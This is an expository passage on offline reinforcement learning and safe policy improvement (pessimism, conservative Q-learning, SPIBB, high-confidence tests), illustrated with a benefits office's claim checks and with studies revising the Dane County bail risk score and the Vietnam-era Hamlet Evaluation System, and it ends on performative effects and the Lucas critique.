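The office can compare a predicted gain with a measured one only after making the change. Before that, the managers have only their case files. Because staff picked 20% of claims at random for checking, the managers can use those results to estimate what more checks would find. Offline reinforcement learning, which uses only existing records, applies the same idea more generally. The main difficulty is that some options have thousands of records and others hardly any, and the options with few records are the most likely to look better than they are.

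### Why the best-looking option disappoints

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) illustrates the problem with a choice among 1,000 actions. One action succeeds 99% of the time and appears in the records 10,000 times. The other 999 succeed 1% of the time and appear once each. A program that picks the action with the highest recorded success rate will almost always pick a bad one. The good action will have failed about 100 times, while any bad action that succeeded on its only trial will have a perfect record. The chance that none of them succeeded is about 4 in 100,000.

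They also prove a general bound. Let *f*(*x*) be the true value of option *x* and *g*(*x*) its estimated value. If a program picks the option with the highest estimate, its loss compared with the best option is at most

min over *x* of [*f*(best) − *g*(*x*)] + max over *x* of [*g*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)].

The first term is small if at least one good option has a reasonably accurate estimate, so underestimates do little harm unless they affect every good option. The second is small only if no option is greatly overestimated, so a single large overestimate can lead the office to choose a bad option. More records of the present policy would not help, because they improve the estimates only for what the office already does.

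The errors grow when actions have later consequences. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes the mechanism. To value an action, a program adds the reward to the estimated value of what it would do next. If the next action that looks best never appears in the records, its estimated value is partly a guess, and an optimistic guess raises the estimated value of every action that leads to it. A program that can act in the world soon tries the action and finds out whether the guess was right, but a program that learns only from records can't test it. In one simulated robot task, a standard safeguard, which takes the lower of two separate estimates, still overestimated the policy's value by about 26 trillion.

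### What the office can tell from 400 checks and from 12

Suppose the office received 2,000 claims last year from people with varying earnings and checked 400 of them. It also received 60 claims from people with earnings abroad and checked 12. A check costs £30 in staff time and delay, and finding a wrong payment saves £120, so checks pay for themselves if they find an error at least 25% of the time. Staff found errors in 35% of the varying-earnings claims they checked and 50% of the foreign-earnings claims they checked, so on average a check saved £12 more than it cost in the first group and £30 more in the second. On these figures, the managers should expand checks on foreign earnings first.

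A standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the margin of error for a success rate estimated from *n* independent cases:

margin = √[ln(2/δ) / 2*n*],

where δ is the chance of being wrong that the office will accept. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. The margin is about 7 percentage points for 400 checks and 39 for 12.

| Class of claim | Checks | Errors found | Low estimate | Gain per check at the low estimate |
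|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying earnings | 400 | 35% | 28% | £4 |
| Earnings abroad | 12 | 50% | 11% | −£17 |

A pessimistic office ranks the classes by their low estimates, so it checks more of the varying-earnings claims and leaves the others at 20%. It may be wrong about the smaller class, where the true rate could be as high as 89%, but it won't expand checks just because six of 12 checks happened to find something.

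The formula holds whatever the true rate is, but its margins are wider than necessary. A less cautious calculation would give a margin of about 5 points for the 400 checks. The number of comparisons affects the margin more. If the managers reviewed 100 classes and wanted 95% confidence that all the margins held, the margin for 400 checks would rise to just over 10 points. The low estimate would then drop just below 25%, and even the varying-earnings class would fail.

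### Lowering the value of unfamiliar actions

Conservative Q-learning, the method that Kumar and colleagues introduced, builds pessimism into the estimates themselves. Q(*s*, *a*) stands for the estimated return from taking action *a* in situation *s* and following the policy afterwards. An ordinary program adjusts Q until it fits the records. The conservative version minimises

α × [average Q of the new policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions] + ½ × average squared error on the records,

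where α sets the amount of caution. The part in brackets pushes down the value of whatever the new policy favours and pushes up the value of what staff actually did. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the error term anchors the recorded actions, so most of the downward pressure falls on actions outside the records.

When a program stores a separate value for every action, each update subtracts

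α × [π(*a*)/π_b(*a*) − 1]

from the value of action *a*, where π is the new policy and π_b the one that produced the records. Averaged over the new policy's choices, the subtraction comes to α times the chi-squared divergence between the two policies, as *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out. For the office, a move from 20% to 30% costs 0.06α and a move to 50% costs 0.56α. Raising telephone calls from 0.1% of claims to 10% costs 9.8α, because the records show so few of them.

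Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the new policy's estimated value is very unlikely to exceed its true value. In the robot task with the 26 trillion error, their estimate was about 7 too low. They also compared final performance on a scale where an expert scores about 100. In a simulated walking task with records that mixed expert and random behaviour, their method scored 91, the best earlier method scored 2.7, and imitating the records scored 0.7. When all the records came from one mediocre policy, their method scored 79 and an earlier method scored 81. The advantage was therefore greatest where the records contained some good behaviour to pick out. These test results are from 2020 and from simulated robots.

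A single α does not account for how much evidence there is for each class of claim. The office's staff check 20% of claims in both classes, so the penalty for checking more is the same in both, although the records contain 400 checks of varying-earnings claims and only 12 of foreign-earnings claims. With α set at £10, the best policy would check 30% of the varying-earnings claims and 44% of the foreign-earnings claims, making the larger change where the evidence is weaker. The theorem allows for this by requiring a larger α where there are fewer records, but a designer who sets the same α for everything loses that protection.

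### Keeping the present policy where records are thin

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) count the records directly. Their method, which they present in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* and call SPIBB, follows one rule:

if *N*(*s*, *a*) < *N*\*, then π_new(*a*|*s*) = π_b(*a*|*s*).

Here *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the records show action *a* in situation *s*, and *N*\* is a threshold that the designer chooses. Every action with a count below the threshold keeps its present probability. The program gives all the remaining probability to whichever other action has the highest estimated value.

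With a threshold of 20, the office does not change how it handles foreign-earnings claims. It has only 12 checks of these claims on record, so it keeps checking 20% of them. It also keeps paying the other 80% unchecked, because that is the only other action available.

In the varying-earnings class, by contrast, SPIBB may recommend a very large change. In the toy office, checks work well when staff are clear and badly when they are busy. A year of 2,000 claims would include about 320 checks made when clear and 80 made when busy, and both counts meet SPIBB's minimum. SPIBB would then check every claim when the office is clear and none when it is busy, which raises the return from 5.64 to 7.63. It can make this change because the records cover everything the new policy does, whereas a trust region of the usual size would not allow it in one step.

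When a program decides which claims an office checks before paying, records of the present policy can be used to judge a change only if someone noted whether the office was busy. Without that note, the records show an average score of 0.8 for checks and 0.5 for unchecked payments, so the program has staff check every claim. Staff are then permanently busy and the return falls to 1. Counting the records protects against chance but not against unrecorded facts, so the office would still need to limit how far the policy changes at once.

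The theory behind SPIBB demands far more records than any office has. Laroche and colleagues start from an earlier result, which guarantees that the new policy is at most ζ worse than the old one if every action in every situation has at least

8*V*² / [ζ²(1 − γ)²] × ln(2*SA*2^*S* / δ)

records, where *S* is the number of situations, *A* the number of actions and *V* the largest possible return. For the toy office, with ζ = 0.5 and 95% confidence, that is about 2 million records of each action in each condition. SPIBB lets some actions fall short by leaving them alone, but the threshold needed for a useful guarantee remains enormous. In the experiments, Laroche and colleagues mostly set it between 5 and 20.

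Those low thresholds worked well. In a small grid where the program had to reach a far corner, the present policy scored 0.4 and the best possible one 0.6. The researchers generated a new set of records 100,000 times and averaged the worst 1% of outcomes. Ordinary offline learning improved on the present policy on average but sometimes produced disastrous policies, even with many records, because some actions were so rare under the present policy that they appeared in the records only once or twice. A version of SPIBB scored higher than the present policy even in its worst 1%. In a simulated helicopter task, ordinary learning made the policy worse on average, while SPIBB with a threshold of 8 or more improved both the average and the worst 10%.

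The version that did best relaxes the rule, letting a program take a rarely recorded action less often than the present policy does, but not more often. It has no guarantee, and Laroche and colleagues suggest that it benefits from a present policy whose usual actions are better than average. It would also let the office abandon telephone calls after three unlucky ones. Laroche and colleagues acknowledge that when more records are expected, a program may do better to keep trying rarely recorded actions.

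### Adopting only what passes a test

A third approach leaves the search free and puts the caution at the end. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) set it out in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*:

1. Put a fifth of the records in one set and the rest in another.
2. Use the smaller set to find one candidate policy.
3. Use the larger set to calculate a low estimate of the candidate's return, L(candidate), at a chosen confidence level such as 95%.
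4. Adopt the candidate if L(candidate) ≥ J(present), where J is the return. Otherwise, report that no solution was found and keep the present policy.

Splitting the records serves the same purpose as Cox's separation of those who choose a change from those who judge it.

The third step estimates the results of a policy that nobody has followed by reweighting the records of the present one. For a move from checking 20% of payments to checking 30%, each recorded check counts 1.5 times (0.3/0.2) and each unchecked payment 0.875 times (0.7/0.8). If results depend on a whole sequence of decisions, the weights multiply. A run of 20 claims with eight checks gets a weight of 5.2, while a typical run with four gets 0.6. As sequences get longer, a few unusual runs dominate the estimate, and Laroche and colleagues cite a finding that the number of records needed grows exponentially with the length of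 the sequence.

In a standard task where a program drives an underpowered car up a hill, the strictest version found an improvement with 900 recorded attempts. Holding the candidate closer to the present policy, with the distance chosen by cross-validation, cut this to 400, since a candidate with less freedom is less likely to fit chance patterns. A looser statistical method needed as few as 50. Although the permitted error rate was 5%, the program approved a worse policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases in this task and never in the other two, one of which used real data on website advertising. Thomas and colleagues also tried conservative policy iteration on their grid task, where it had not changed the policy even once after 1,400 attempts, the most their charts showed.

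The 5% risk applies to one decision, so an incremental reformer who tests each step separately may still be quite likely to adopt a worse policy at some point. The original paper put the risk over any number of repeated decisions at no more than 10%. Thomas (2017) corrected this in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, which puts the risk of adopting at least one worse policy over *k* decisions at no more than *k* times δ, the risk allowed for each decision. An office that makes ten quarterly changes at 95% confidence therefore faces a risk of up to 50%. To keep the total to 5%, it needs 99.5% confidence each time, which widens the margin for 400 checks from 7 points to 9.

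### Getting more from few records

Recent work tries to reduce the data these methods need. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, pool records from situations that share the same underlying probability. A robot part may fail equally often in many positions, so a failure in one is evidence about all of them. The designer must know that the probabilities are equal, but not what they are. Engelen and colleagues also discard any action whose best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of another, which requires no records. Together, the techniques reduced the data SPIBB needed by several orders of magnitude on their test problems.

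If the office had 30 small classes with 12 checks each, pooling them would give it 360 checks and a margin of 7 points. But staff would need good reason to believe that errors are equally common in all 30 classes, perhaps because claimants fill in the same confusing form. If staff were wrong, the narrow margin would be misleading.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) address a different gap in SPIBB, which assumes that the present policy is safe to copy. Their method, in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adds a shield, a filter that removes dangerous actions before the program chooses. The designer lists the situations to avoid and those to reach. The program puts a margin of error around every probability in the records, assumes the worst values within those margins, and allows an action only if

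worst-case chance of reaching the goal without harm > 1 − θ,

where θ is the risk the designer will accept. It applies the same filter to the present policy, so a harmful practice doesn't survive merely because it is established.

Across four simulated tasks, shielding mostly improved both average and worst-case results when records were few. In the largest task, a maze with two moving ghosts, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every data size. The method requires the designer to know which events are possible, though not how likely they are. Showing that a harm is rare also takes many records. If no family in the files has lost its home after a check, the office would need about 18,000 such records to show that the risk is below 1% using Hoeffding's formula, or about 370 using a formula designed for rare events.

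A policy can also leave some cases undecided. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) use half the records to find the rule that performs best on them and all the rules that do nearly as well. Where one of these gives a different decision from the best rule, the policy may abstain and pass the case to an expert or a safe default. They use the other half of the records to choose which abstaining version to use. If "check when earnings rise by 20%" and "check when earnings rise by 30%" do about equally well, the office might send claims with rises between 20% and 30% to a supervisor.

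They score an abstention as the average result of the two actions plus a small bonus *p*. The resulting policy's shortfall from the best rule is then at most proportional to

[*d* ln(*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)] / (*pn*κ²),

where *n* is the number of records, *d* measures how complicated the rules may be, and κ is the lowest probability with which either action occurred in the records. Four times as many records cut this limit to roughly a quarter, whereas without the bonus they would only halve it. The bonus is an assumption about the supervisor, who must do better than a coin toss and have time for the referrals.

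The office checks 20% of claims at random, so κ is 0.2. If it checked only 2%, the limit would be 100 times as large for the same number of claims, because the limit is proportional to 1/κ². Records are useful for judging a change only if the present policy already does some of what the change would do.

### Analysing only the differences

SPIBB is close to Lindblom's advice to study only the respects in which two policies differ. It needs evidence only about the actions whose probabilities it changes, and doesn't have to evaluate either policy where the new one copies the old.

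Lindblom's official, however, chooses a few differences because they are easy to think about, while the program is limited to those the files cover. The official can therefore consider an untried neighbouring policy, such as a new letter, and ask colleagues what it would do. SPIBB cannot, because an action with no records keeps its present probability of zero. But the program may allow a change from 20% to 100%, which Lindblom would hardly call incremental. Both the official and the program neglect some consequences. Lindblom relied on outsiders to object, but their objections enter the program's calculation only if someone records them and counts them in the reward.

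Reformers who follow Popper would object that these methods stop at gaps in the records, because they see such a gap as the best reason to run an experiment. Under the pessimistic rule, the office keeps checking 20% of foreign-earnings claims because it has records of only 12 checks. At that rate, it adds 12 more a year.

If checks really find errors in half of these claims, about 30 checks would be enough to raise the low estimate above 25%. The office would need 18 months to collect the remaining 18 at its present rate, but less than four months if it checked every claim. The managers should fix the number in advance, because looking at the results after each check and stopping when they are favorable would make the margin of error too narrow. Programs that can explore often do the opposite and choose the option with the best *high* estimate. The high estimates are 89% for foreign earnings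 and 42% for varying earnings, so such a program would start with foreign earnings, the smaller class.

Pessimism makes sense when a program has one chance to choose and can never learn more. An office that will still be handling claims next year is seldom in that position. Learning in steps worked better in Thomas and colleagues' experiments. With 200 attempts in the car task, two of their statistical methods scored about 0.6 when all the attempts came from the original policy. They scored between 0.7 and 0.86 when the program adopted each approved improvement and used it to gather the next records, because better policies produced more useful records. This supports Lindblom's cycle of comparing, choosing and repeating, at least in a simulator.

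### When caution protects a bad policy

All three approaches favour the present policy when the evidence is uncertain, even if that policy is poor. Critics of incrementalism make the same complaint about officials, and the experiments partly support it. When Laroche and colleagues started from a bad policy in one set of random problems, ordinary learning improved it easily and safely, but SPIBB was too cautious until the records became plentiful. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that conservative Q-learning did worse in two robot tasks as the share of random behaviour in the records increased.

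Buckman and colleagues show that for some methods, more records do not correct the fault. If a method penalises distance from the recorded policy, the penalty remains even when the records leave nothing uncertain, so the program may never reach the best policy. In their version, the program just imitates the records if the penalty weight is at least 1 − γ, which is 0.1 when γ is 0.9.

Their remedy is to penalise uncertainty instead, as the office does when it uses low estimates. The penalty shrinks as records accumulate, so a good change eventually passes. The penalty has to differ between options, because subtracting the same amount from all of them would not change their ranking. The remedy is harder to apply to neural networks. Buckman and colleagues thought in 2020 that nobody could yet calculate uncertainty properly for them. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*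 (2019) offers a gentler alternative to SPIBB's sharp threshold, letting a program make small changes to uncertain actions instead of freezing them. With a threshold of 10, it improved both safety and average results.

No formula helps if nobody collects the missing records. If an office never telephones claimants, in ten years it will still have no evidence about whether telephoning works.

Too little caution is fairly easy to recognise. The chosen options are mostly those with few records, results regularly fall short of predictions, and a good average hides occasional disasters. Too much caution can be mistaken for prudence. In Laroche and colleagues' grid, a method that planned for the worst case learned to stay in the middle, where it had the most records, and ignored the goal. With few records, Galesloot and colleagues' shielded programs moved so carefully across a simulated frozen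 lake that they avoided every hole but never reached the goal. In an overly cautious office, every review would end with a finding of insufficient evidence, and the same classes of claim would come up each year with the same few checks.

The managers can't tell from the changes they adopt whether they have rejected good ones, because a rejected change leaves no results. To find out, they could try a few of the rejected changes on a small random share of claims, choosing only changes whose harm they could repair.

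## Testing cautious revision on two real public rules

Because the benefits office randomly picks which claims to check, its files contain both checked and unchecked claims of the same kind. Most public rules leave no such record. Under a fixed formula, everyone with the same characteristics gets the same treatment, so nobody sees what the alternative would have done. Two studies have tried to improve such formulas while limiting the risk of making them worse. One concerns bail in Wisconsin, and the other concerns air strikes in the Vietnam War.

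### A risk score for judges

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no money, or to demand cash bail. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) examined the Public Safety Assessment, a published formula used to advise the judge.

The formula adds up whole-number weights for risk factors such as past convictions, pending charges and age, but does not use race or gender. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. Anyone with at least four points on the violence scale gets the flag, and the assessment then recommends cash bail and the closest supervision. For most other arrestees, it recommends a signature bond if both scores are below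 5 and cash bail otherwise.

The researchers had run a field experiment in which they randomly chose, case by case, whether one judge saw the assessment. They analysed 1,891 first arrests, and the judge saw the assessment in 948 of them.

This design can show whether the assessment helps, but not directly whether a different formula would help more, because the researchers did not vary the formula. An arrestee with three violence points never got the flag, and one with five always did. To estimate the results of a new checking rate, the benefits office can reweight its records by dividing by the probability of each action under the present policy. That method fails here because the present formula gives zero probability to any flag decision that a new formula would change. SPIBB, which keeps the present policy wherever there are few records, could never change such a rule.

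### Reasoning from the worst case

Ben-Michael and colleagues fill the gap by assuming a limit on how quickly effects can change between similar people. Suppose the benefits office scored every claim from 0 to 6 risk points and checked only those with four or more. Checks find errors in 30% of claims with four points, 36% with five and 42% with six. Nobody has checked a claim with three points. If the error rate changes by at most 6 percentage points for each risk point, between 24% and 36% of three-point claims must contain errors. At the costs used earlier, a check breaks even when 25% of claims contain errors. Checking three-point claims could therefore lose up to £1.20 each, so a cautious office leaves the rule unchanged.

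If the managers assumed that the rate changes by at most 4 percentage points, the worst case would be 26% and they would extend the checks. They can rule out that assumption from their records, because the rate rises by 6 points from one group to the next. But they cannot confirm the 6-point limit for claims that nobody has checked.

The general method considers every pattern of outcomes *m* that fits both the records and the assumption. It finds the pattern under which each candidate rule π does worst compared with the present rule, then picks the candidate whose worst result is best:

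max over π of min over *m* of [V(π, *m*) − V(present)],

where V is the average value of the results. The present rule is always one of the candidates, and its gain over itself is zero. The method therefore changes nothing unless a revision comes out ahead even in the worst case. With unlimited records and a correct assumption, the chosen rule can't be worse on average than the present one.

### What the Dane County records supported

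Ben-Michael and colleagues assigned a loss of 1 to each violence flag, because a flag can lead to detention, and a loss of *u* to each new violent crime. Removing one person's flag is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of a new violent crime by less than 1/*u*, which is about 14 percentage points when *u* is 7 and 8 points when *u* is 13. A "safe" revision can thus allow more violence, provided that the added loss from crime is smaller than the loss avoided by removing flags.

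The researchers then estimated the effect of showing judges the assessment at each number of violence points, using cases in which the judge had not seen it as a comparison. Among unflagged arrestees, the effect differed by at most 1.6 percentage points between neighbouring point totals, so the researchers could extend the estimate to people with four or five points fairly confidently. Among flagged arrestees, the effect jumped by 43 percentage points between five points and six, so they had almost no basis for predicting how a flag would affect people with three or fewer. The records could therefore support a more lenient flag but not a stricter one.

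When a new violent crime is counted as up to seven times as bad as a flag, the method raises the threshold for flagging someone from four points to six. It does so even if effects can vary ten times as fast as the records suggest. The new threshold would flag 95% fewer people. Showing the judge the assessment had no clear effect on new violence except among people with six points. It raised the judge's use of cash bail by over 30 percentage points among people with more than four points, but there was no corresponding drop in violent crime among those with five.

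The other parts of the assessment gave less scope for change.

| Part of the assessment | Result of the worst-case method | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the violence flag | Rises from 4 to 6 when *u* is 7 or less; stays at 4 when *u* is 13 or more, if effects may vary three times as fast as observed | Flags at five points brought more cash bail without less violence |
| Weights behind the flag | Less weight on violent convictions and a violent current charge; old weights return when *u* reaches 14 | The records show flagged and unflagged people with each risk factor |
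| Scores for missed court dates and new crimes | No change | Six levels each, and few records of alternatives at any level |
| Matrix that recommends cash bail | No change, except when *u* is low | Small, uncertain effects; only three cash-bail cases with a new-crime score of 3 |

The new weights also depend on the assumption that the effects of the risk factors simply add together. The researchers found some evidence against this assumption and warned readers not to overinterpret the result. When they allowed pairs of factors to interact, the method kept the old weights.

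Choosing between 7 and 13 for *u* is a value judgment. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite a survey in which half of respondents rated being assaulted as equivalent to between five days and six months of detention. If a flag were as harmful as a month's detention, *u* would be between one-sixth and 6, and any *u* in that range would support a revision. But a flag is only a recommendation, so it is probably less harmful than a month's detention, which would make *u* higher. When the researchers assigned the harm to the judge's decision instead of the flag, the estimates became too uncertain to support any reliable improvement.

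The statistical guarantee is also weak. The confidence level is 80%, and the theorem adds error terms for limited samples. With 1,891 cases, *u* = 7 and a further 5% risk of failure, these terms allow an average loss of more than 3 per arrestee, on a scale where removing a flag saves 1. Like the trust-region bound, the theorem explains why the method is cautious but gives a county little usable assurance.

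### Scoring regions for air strikes

During the Vietnam War, United States Air Force commanders chose targets partly by using the Hamlet Evaluation System, which rated each region's security from 1 to 5. Regions rated 1 had the highest priority for strikes. The military introduced this version of the system in 1969. In *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization*, Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2024) asked whether data from the period could have improved it soon afterward.

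Every quarter, a joint civilian and military agency collected 169 indicators of military, political, social and economic conditions. The system condensed these into 20 scores for topics such as enemy military activity and public health, each rounded to a whole number from 1 to 5. It combined these scores in stages into military, political and socioeconomic scores, then combined those three into the final rating. It used the same two decision tables throughout, one for pairs of scores and one for sets of three. For example, the table for pairs turned a 2 and a 3 into a 2.

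In the last quarter of 1969, commanders targeted 1,024 of the 1,954 regions. Jia and colleagues compared the ratings with conditions in January 1970, using separate measures of regional safety, the economy and civic society. Each set of scores always led to the same rating, so the records had the same gap as in Dane County. The researchers used a Bayesian model instead of planning for the worst case. The model starts with a range of plausible effects and narrows it as far as the records allow. For each kind of region, it gives the expected gain from changing the rating and the probability that the change does harm.

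Jia and colleagues limit the expected share of regions in groups that lose from a new rule, where a group is a set of regions with the same characteristics. Suppose that under one new rule half the regions gain 4 and the other half lose 2, while under another every region gains 1. The average gain is 1 in both cases, but the first rule makes half the regions worse off. In their main results, the limit was 10%, or about 195 of the 1,954 regions.

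The limit favours changes whose benefits are fairly certain. In another of their examples, one group has an expected gain of 10 with a standard deviation of 10, and another has an expected gain of 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.3. The chance of harm is about 16% in the first group and 0.1% in the second. If the groups are the same size and the rule changes for both, the expected share harmed is 8%. With a 5% limit, the method would change the rule only for the second group, even though the first group's expected gain is ten times as large.

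In simulations with few or noisy records, a limit of about 5% also produced better average results than no limit, because it prevented changes based on chance patterns. However, these probabilities depend on the model's assumptions. When the researchers simulated a fixed rule and assumed that effects change smoothly between similar cases, the method extrapolated further and harmed more groups.

For Vietnam, Jia and colleagues first revised only the table that produces the final rating, then both tables at every stage. The revised systems rated most regions as more secure, which would probably have meant fewer strikes. They generally gave less weight to military scores, especially enemy activity and presence, and more to social and economic ones. In the published version, Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2025) stress that the original system gave too much weight to military factors even when the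 aim was military. They also note that the result could have gone the other way, since lower ratings might have led to strikes that weakened the insurgents.

They describe the original as too pessimistic, meaning that conditions would probably have improved if commanders had seen higher ratings. This doesn't imply that the regions were safer than officials thought.

### Whether the air strikes worked

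*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) used data from the same system. A computer calculated each hamlet's security score as a decimal and rounded it before printing, so commanders saw a 2 for a hamlet at 2.49 and a 3 for an almost identical one at 2.51. They were significantly more likely to bomb hamlets just below a rounding threshold than those just above it, so comparing the two groups comes close to an experiment. In an earlier pilot, when the military calculated the scores but didn't circulate them, the thresholds made no difference.

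Bombing strengthened the insurgency. Going from no strikes to the average level raised the chance that a village had a communist guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 38%. It raised the chance that the communists' political organisation was active by 25 points and the chance of an attack by 9 points. It lowered the chance that the local government collected taxes by 25 points. Worse security then lowered the next quarter's rating, which made further bombing more likely. Jia and colleagues studied a single quarter, so their estimates don't include this cycle.

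Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The army relied on overwhelming firepower, while the marines placed soldiers in communities and supported development programmes. Hamlets on the marines' side had fewer attacks, and their residents viewed the United States and the South Vietnamese government more favourably. The two services may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that there was a better alternative to bombing, one that a security rating could not represent.

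A revised rating could have reduced the strikes without anyone deciding whether to bomb. The permitted tables include one that gives every region a 5, because the researchers required only that better scores never produce a worse rating and did not penalize high ratings. But the rating was one of several factors in targeting, and if every region had been rated 5, commanders would probably have ranked them by something else.

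The analysis also assumes that one region's rating doesn't affect another region. If commanders had a fixed number of missions to assign, a higher rating for one region might only have moved the bombs to another. The outcomes don't include a separate count of the people killed by the strikes. Dell and Querubin could question the strikes because they studied the effects of the bombing itself, whereas Jia and colleagues took the commanders' response to the ratings as given.

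### How incremental the revisions were

Both studies left most of the existing system in place. In Dane County, the researchers kept the risk factors and the number of levels in each score, and treated the judge's way of using the advice as fixed. In the Vietnam study, they kept the 20 scores and the order in which the system combined them. The researchers did not examine whether a county should hold people who can't pay bail or whether an air force should bomb populated regions.

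Ben-Michael and colleagues recommend limited adjustments because a very flexible formula can fit chance patterns, and because officials may be unwilling or unable to replace a whole system. They accept that more flexible formulas could do better in principle, but think those gains are unlikely in practice. Jia and colleagues kept the structure of the Hamlet system because it contained substantial expert knowledge, and because they wanted the result to be transparent and easy to compare with the original.

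These reasons resemble Lindblom's, and they are good ones for a county that wants to improve its formula next year. They are much weaker for the Hamlet system, because the expert knowledge in its structure served a bombing campaign that was failing to achieve its own aims.

Revisions that kept a rule's structure were not always small or clear. Raising a threshold from four to six changes only one number, and officials could look for its effects, as Popper advised. Yet it removes 95% of flags, and its KL divergence is infinite because people with five points go from always having the flag to never having it. The full revision of the Hamlet system could alter any of 150 table entries. Jia and colleagues found the new tables so hard to interpret directly that they used a separate measure of each score's influence to explain them.

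Neither study reports consulting the people whom the rules affect. The Vietnam study includes villagers only through survey data. Ben-Michael and colleagues say it would be inappropriate for them to choose *u*, and suggest policymakers and affected communities might need to choose it together. They also point out that a rule is safe only by the values of whoever sets the costs. An arrestee who loses a job while in jail may value the results very differently from a county official.

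Reporting results for a range of weights makes that disagreement easier to handle. Someone who thinks a violent crime is three times as bad as a flag and someone who thinks it is six times as bad can both support the new threshold. Lindblom judged policies by this kind of agreement. Someone who thinks a violent crime is 15 times as bad would still object, and nothing in the records could settle the dispute.

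Neither study put a revised rule into use, which is the largest departure from incremental reform. Ben-Michael and colleagues call their work a "proof of concept", and the new Hamlet ratings came half a century after the war. Both studies include Lindblom's comparison of the present policy with its alternatives, but not the trial and correction that should follow. They offer no evidence that the revised rules would have worked as predicted.

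A trial in Dane County would supply the missing records. If the county raised the threshold, it would learn what happens when the judge sees no flag for people with four or five points. It could learn more by choosing the threshold at random for a limited period, but many people would object to bail advice that depended on chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues developed their method for cases where randomising a formula is unethical or impractical. They warn that if the records in such a case support no change, this does not show that the present rule is a good one.

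### Limits on harm to individuals

A rule that improves the average outcome, even within every group, can still harm many people. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) gives the example of an intervention that helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. A decision-maker who looks only at averages would use it on everyone.

Their method limits a different quantity:

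probability that a person receives the intervention and does worse than without it ≤ α.

If α is 5% and the office applies the policy to 1,000 new claimants, it should expect to harm at most 50. The method treats each decision as a statistical test of whether the person would be harmed and intervenes only when the evidence against harm is strong enough.

Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the intervention, so the method relies on partial evidence. Suppose an agency tests whether a new letter gets more claimants to return a form on time. The new letter can't have harmed a claimant who received it and returned the form on time. It also couldn't have made things worse for a claimant who got the old letter and missed the deadline. The others might have been harmed, so the method counts them cautiously. In a randomised experiment, the guarantee holds for any sample size and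 doesn't depend on a correct model of outcomes, but it does require future claimants to resemble those in the experiment. Jin and Egami applied the method to an AI intervention meant to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories, and kept the harm rate within the chosen limit.

The limit applies to everyone the office considers, including those who don't get the letter. If α is 5% and only 10% of claimants get the letter, the guarantee would allow half of those who get it to be harmed. An office that wants to protect the recipients would need a stricter limit.

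The method also needs records of people with and without the intervention, so it couldn't revise the Dane County flag. It could help decide which cases should come with an assessment, because the researchers randomised whether the judge saw one. But if the only outcome measured is a new violent crime, a person who spends weeks in jail and commits no crime counts as unharmed.

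## Allowing for people who respond to the change

If the benefits office checks more claims, claimants may take more care over their forms. Some may learn which answers attract a check, and others may stop claiming. When a policy changes people's behaviour in this way, researchers call the change a performative effect. The bounds on step size do not account for such effects, because they assume that a claim of a given kind is as likely to contain an error as before.

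Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas criticised the practice of forecasting a new policy's effects from relationships observed under an old one. Past data seemed to show that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher, so a government might have expected to reduce unemployment by allowing more inflation. But once firms and workers expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the gain in employment disappears. More data collected under the old policy would not have revealed this, because people were still acting on their old expectations.

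One response is to trust such forecasts only for modest changes. Harrison (2014), an economist at the Bank of England, applies a test that Leeper and Zha proposed in 2003. Under this test, an estimated effect is reliable only if the change is unlikely to make people revise their beliefs about how policy will be conducted. This is a kind of trust region measured in beliefs instead of actions, and a change can be small by one measure but large by the other. The office could raise its rate from 20% to 22% without any claimant noticing. It could also announce a crackdown but leave the rate at 20%, which is a step of zero nats, and still change how thousands of people fill in their forms.

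### An office that keeps re-optimising

Suppose that when the office checks a share *p* of claims, the share containing errors is 0.30 − 0.4*p*. At the present rate of 20%, that is 22% of claims. The office's net gain per claim is

*p* × (error rate) − *p*²/6,

counted in wrong payments. The first term is the share of claims in which staff catch an error. The second is the cost of checking, which rises faster than the number of checks because queues lengthen. At 20% the gain is 0.037, or 37 wrong payments for every 1,000 claims.

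Managers who assume the error rate will stay at 22% will choose the share of claims to check, *p*, that maximises 0.22*p* − *p*²/6. That share is three times the error rate, or 66%, and they expect a gain of 73 per 1,000. But claimants respond, the error rate falls to 3.6%, and the office loses 49 per 1,000. The managers recalculate using the new error rate and cut checks to 11% of claims. Errors rise again, so they increase checks to 77%. This eliminates errors, so the managers stop checking, and from then on they alternate between checking 90% of claims and checking none.

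If the managers move only halfway to the calculated rate each time, the swings die out. The rate goes to 43%, then to 41%, and stays there. But the gain at 41% is 28 per 1,000, which is lower than the gain at the starting rate. The best rate is 26%, with a gain of 40 per 1,000.

Smaller steps do not solve this. The table applies the office's limit of 0.01 nats per step.

| New checking rate | Error rate last observed | Gain expected per 1,000 claims | Gain after claimants respond |
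|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 22.0% | 46 | 40 |
| 33% | 19.6% | 47 | 37 |
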